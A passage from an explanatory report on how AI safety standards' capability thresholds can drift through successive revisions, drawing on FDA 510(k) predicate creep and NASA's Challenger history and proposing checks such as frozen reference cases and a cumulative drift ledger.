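Suppose the developer of the model in the elicitation example had withdrawn it before anyone tried the larger token budget. The entry might read: "This result is historical. The model scored 45% under version 1.0.0 in March 2026, with 1 million tokens per task. It was not rerun because the developer withdrew it in January 2027. Version 2.0.0 allows 5 million tokens, which raised a similar model's score by seven points, so this model might not have passed. This result should not be used to support a new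 approval."

The scope of a verdict needs the same care. Anthropic's February report has an appendix listing all Claude models by release date, which helps readers work out the models a rating covers. METR limited its review of that report's section on automated research to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. When METR updated the review, it kept the original available and listed the differences in an appendix, so readers who had relied on the original could check whether the part they had used was still valid. METR also promised to update the review again if changes to Anthropic's public report materially affected METR's opinions.

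## Detecting drift that builds up over several revisions

If reviewers compare each new version of a standard only with the one before it, they can approve every amendment and still end up with a limit they would have rejected at the start.

### How small shifts add up

Suppose the drafters of the invented programming standard treat any shift of up to 3 points as negligible. Six revisions in a row could each loosen the limit by 3 points and pass the drafters' check, but together they would move it by 18 points, from 50% to the equivalent of 68% on the original suite.

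Random errors add up more slowly than errors in the same direction because some of them cancel out. Each time drafters link a new suite to an old one, the converted limit is slightly wrong. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of *s*, their total after *n* links has a standard deviation of *s*√*n*. If *s* is 2 points, the total has a standard deviation of 4 points after four links.

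In practice, the errors may not cancel, because developers have a reason to contest an error that tightens the standard but not one that loosens it. If drafters corrected all the tightening errors and left the rest, the average revision would loosen the limit by 2 / √(2π), or about 0.8 points.

| Revisions | Each loosens by 3 points | Random errors of 2 points (standard deviation of the total) | Same errors, with only the tightening ones corrected (average total) |
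|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 18 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 27 | 6 | 7.2 |

### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The best-documented case outside AI is the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law. The FDA cleared 3,173 medical devices this way in 2017, 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

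The FDA may have cleared the predicate, the older device a new one is compared with, by comparing it with an even older device, and so on back to devices sold before the system began in 1976. Many of those early devices never had a proper safety assessment. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes "predicate creep", in which many small differences can add up until a new device barely resembles the one that researchers originally tested.

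#### The DePuy hip implant

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, 52 of them cups or other socket parts. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed a further operation on the implant within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the ASR XL worldwide that August. By then about 93,000 patients had received some type of ASR implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences.

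The length of the chain was only part of the problem. As Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain, the ASR XL combined three features that no earlier device had together, and the manufacturer could compare each feature with a different predicate.

Amendments to an AI standard can combine in the same way. Suppose the standard requires safeguards for any model that scores above 50%, and a model scores 53%. One team proposes raising the limit to 52%, and another proposes a stricter grader that lowers scores by 2 points. Each team tests its change alone against the current version and finds that the model still needs safeguards. With both changes, the model scores 51% against a limit of 52% and no longer needs them.

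Tracing a device's full ancestry takes a lot of work, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg tried a shortcut on the da Vinci Si surgical robot. They looked for changes in the product codes that FDA uses to group similar devices. The robot's ancestry had 50 devices under 15 codes, including codes for powered operating tables and surgical gauze. Reviewers can use a new code to find where the technology or its use may have changed, but not to tell whether the change was dangerous.

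#### Devices based on recalled predecessors

A manufacturer can use a recalled device as a predicate unless FDA itself removed the device from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. The recalled devices had also served as predicates for 265 newer ones. Devices based on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have such a recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

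This doesn't prove that the flaw passed down the chain, because some kinds of device may be riskier than others in ways that matching did not remove. The study could also miss important failures, because it counted only Class I recalls. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the hip implant's recall in a less serious class.

#### FDA's defence and reforms

In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D.*, Gottlieb and Shuren (2018) defended the route while proposing to modernise it. They argued that the depth of a review should depend on a device's risk, and that reviewing every device in the same way would delay useful technology. By then, FDA had barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 84% of them since 2012, and had moved metal-on-metal hips to premarket approval, its strictest route.

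*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the probability of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for devices with premarket approval. This difference gives FDA only weak evidence that comparison with a predicate is a good test, because premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

The reform most relevant to AI standards was a plan to let manufacturers meet objective performance criteria instead of matching a particular predicate device. Gottlieb and Shuren wanted this to become the main form of 510(k) review. It breaks the chain of predicates because each device has to meet the criteria directly, although FDA could still let the criteria themselves drift.

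FDA also considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, which accounted for nearly 20% of clearances. It dropped the focus on age after public comments. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that an old implant may have a long safety record, while newer software may be more secure. MedTech Dive reported that a study by Everhart and colleagues found fewer recalls among devices that cited older predicates, which supports FDA's decision. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) adds that citing several predicates was associated with more recalls.

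The 2023 draft instead recommends predicates that:

- FDA cleared using well-established methods
- meet or exceed expected safety and performance
- have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use
- have had no design-related recall.

These recommendations are not binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the document as "under construction", the category for guidance the agency will develop as resources permit. Joseph Ross of Yale, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*, says that closing the loophole for recalled predicates would require an act of Congress.

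An AI developer uses something like a predicate when it argues that a new model is safe because it is hardly more capable than an approved one. Capability can then creep up with each release, much like risk under a moving baseline. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by measuring growth in effective compute from the last model that had a full assessment, so several small increases could add up to the fourfold rise that triggered another full assessment.

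### Drift by reinterpretation at NASA

A criterion can also drift far without anyone amending its text. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on shuttle flights for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to find out why the agency kept flying.

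Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence that repeated from one space shuttle launch to the next. Engineers found damage and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The first such decision set a numerical standard for acceptable damage, and the successful flight that followed made it a precedent. Engineers and managers came to accept more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

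NASA staff mostly followed the rules while their acceptance criteria drifted. After severe damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before every later flight until Challenger. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident regarded the waivers as violations. However, Vaughan found that a launch constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review.

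NASA's layers of review did not stop the drift either. At the lowest level, engineers argued over thick packets of charts for a day, but by the top level the case was two pages long and took ten minutes to present. Outside safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently and saw only the problems that NASA's engineers had classed as serious.

The Commission's harsher reading is the main challenge to this account. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to launching because of the cold forecast. NASA managers went ahead and did not tell their superiors about the dispute. A cultural explanation can make such choices look less blameworthy than they were. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round makes the next seem safe. Vaughan rejects the comparison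 because engineers had analysed the damage before each flight.

Vaughan's evidence about the rules is strong, but it doesn't fully address Feynman's criticism. If damaged O-rings gave each launch a 4% chance of disaster, ten launches in a row would still succeed about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰). Even a careful procedure would underestimate that risk if it treated each safe return as important evidence. Vaughan's theory is also hard to use for prediction, because she found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the records for many other shuttle parts, most of which never caused a disaster.

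The investigation of the 2003 Columbia accident found the same pattern in how NASA had handled foam strikes on the shuttle's wing. This finding is less independent of Vaughan's work than it seems, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter of the investigators' report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

An AI company could repeat this pattern with an alert threshold. Staff might accept a score just above the threshold because the test seems too easy. If the release causes no visible harm, they might cite that decision when the next model scores slightly higher. A changelog would not record these decisions.

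### Five checks for accumulated drift

#### Frozen reference cases

Maintainers can keep a permanent set of case files, each with a model's raw answers, the testing conditions, the original verdict and the reasons for it. Forty files might be enough if at least half are close to the acceptance limit. After every amendment, several reviewers judge all the files under the amended standard without seeing earlier verdicts.

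Another group judges the same files under the old text. If its verdicts differ from the original ones, people have started to read the same words differently, which is the kind of drift Vaughan describes. The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If eight verdicts change and all eight become more lenient, the probability that all eight would change in the same direction by chance is 0.8% (2 × 0.5⁸), assuming the cases are independent and either direction is equally likely.

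Frozen cases can't reveal problems with capabilities they don't cover. A set from 2026 in which every model works alone would not show that a new wording is too lenient towards teams of agents. Maintainers should add cases with each version and keep all the old ones. They also need new reviewers from time to time, since people who remember a case may repeat their earlier verdict.

METR and Epoch AI do something similar for scores when they rerun older models after changing a test. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks do not seem to include frozen cases for their written thresholds.

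#### Running both versions in parallel

For a fixed period, such as six months, testers can apply both the old and new versions of the standard to every new model. The stricter verdict counts until the period ends, and the maintainers publish every case where the two verdicts differ. In an ordinary transition period, a developer can often choose one version and skip the other.

Agreement between the versions is weak evidence if few models are tested on both. If ten models all get the same verdict from both versions, the verdicts could still differ for up to 26% of similar models, at 95% confidence. Models far from the limit provide even less evidence, because almost any two versions would give them the same verdict. Parallel running also compares only neighbouring versions, so all six of the 3-point steps could pass.

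METR came close to this when it ran five models with both its old and new testing software, but that was a single comparison, and no verdicts depended on it.

#### Comparing with the original version

Drafters can link the current suite directly to version 1 as well as to the previous version. If each link has a standard error of 2 points, a single 3-point shift is hard to tell from noise. After six such shifts in the same direction, a direct link to version 1 would show an 18-point change with the same 2-point standard error, which is too large to attribute to noise. Adding the six separate links would give the same total, but with a standard error of 4.9 points.

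A direct link may be impossible if every current model scores near the maximum on the old suite. For written thresholds, reviewers can still judge the same cases under the first and latest wordings. They should also compare the latest wording with the previous one, because the two comparisons can give different impressions. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's research threshold was looser than version 3.1 but led to the same verdict as version 3.0 on the disputed case of slowing progress.

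The original version may also have been wrong. Anthropic gave a reason for no longer requiring its ASL-3 safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. A comparison with version 1 would show that the rule is looser, but reviewers would still have to judge whether the reason was good.

#### A cumulative ledger

A ledger records how far each revision moved the limit, measured in points on the original suite. Once the running total reaches a set amount, the whole standard needs a full review. The ledger includes deliberate changes, because a good reason for each 3-point step does not justify the 18-point total. In this example, a total of 5 points in either direction triggers a review:

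| Revision | Effect on the limit (+ loosens, − tightens) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters round the limit up after deleting faulty tasks | +3 | +3 |
| Testers allow a larger token budget | −1 | +2 |
| A new rubric rejects some correct answers | +2 | +4 |
| A later check finds that new tasks are harder than estimated | +2 | +6, full review |

The full review must either justify the new limit with evidence about the risk or restore the old one. The running total can then return to zero, but a second total should never reset. Otherwise the limit could drift another 5 points after every review. Each risk also needs its own totals, so that a stricter biology test can't cancel out a looser cybersecurity test.

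A ledger contains only the shifts that somebody noticed. After four links with standard errors of 2 points each, a total of zero is compatible with a real shift of almost 8 points either way (1.96 × 4). The ledger should therefore show the margin of error, and maintainers should make a new comparison with version 1 when that margin is wide. Changes in interpretation don't appear in the ledger unless the frozen cases reveal them. Wording changes have no natural size in points, but maintainers can record how many frozen cases change verdict.

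ISO has a crude version of this rule. It allows at most two amendments per edition of a standard, including AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, regardless of how much each amendment changes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's changelogs list changes without adding up their effects.

#### Outside reviewers who apply the old text

A company can give outside reviewers the original standard and the evidence on a current model, but withhold its own verdict and the latest wording. If the reviewers would require safeguards and the company does not, the company has to explain which amendment or change of interpretation made the difference. Because the reviewers took no part in the earlier compromises, they are less likely to treat those compromises as precedents.

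Even so, they may read old words in a modern way. "Significant help" could mean less to someone who uses AI every day than it did to the people who wrote the phrase in 2023. Notes from the original drafters, with examples on both sides of the limit, would reduce this problem.

Outsiders also depend on the company for evidence, as NASA's regulators did, so they should choose their own sample of raw test results rather than rely on a summary. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest example in AI, but the published reviews do not systematically give verdicts under each earlier wording.
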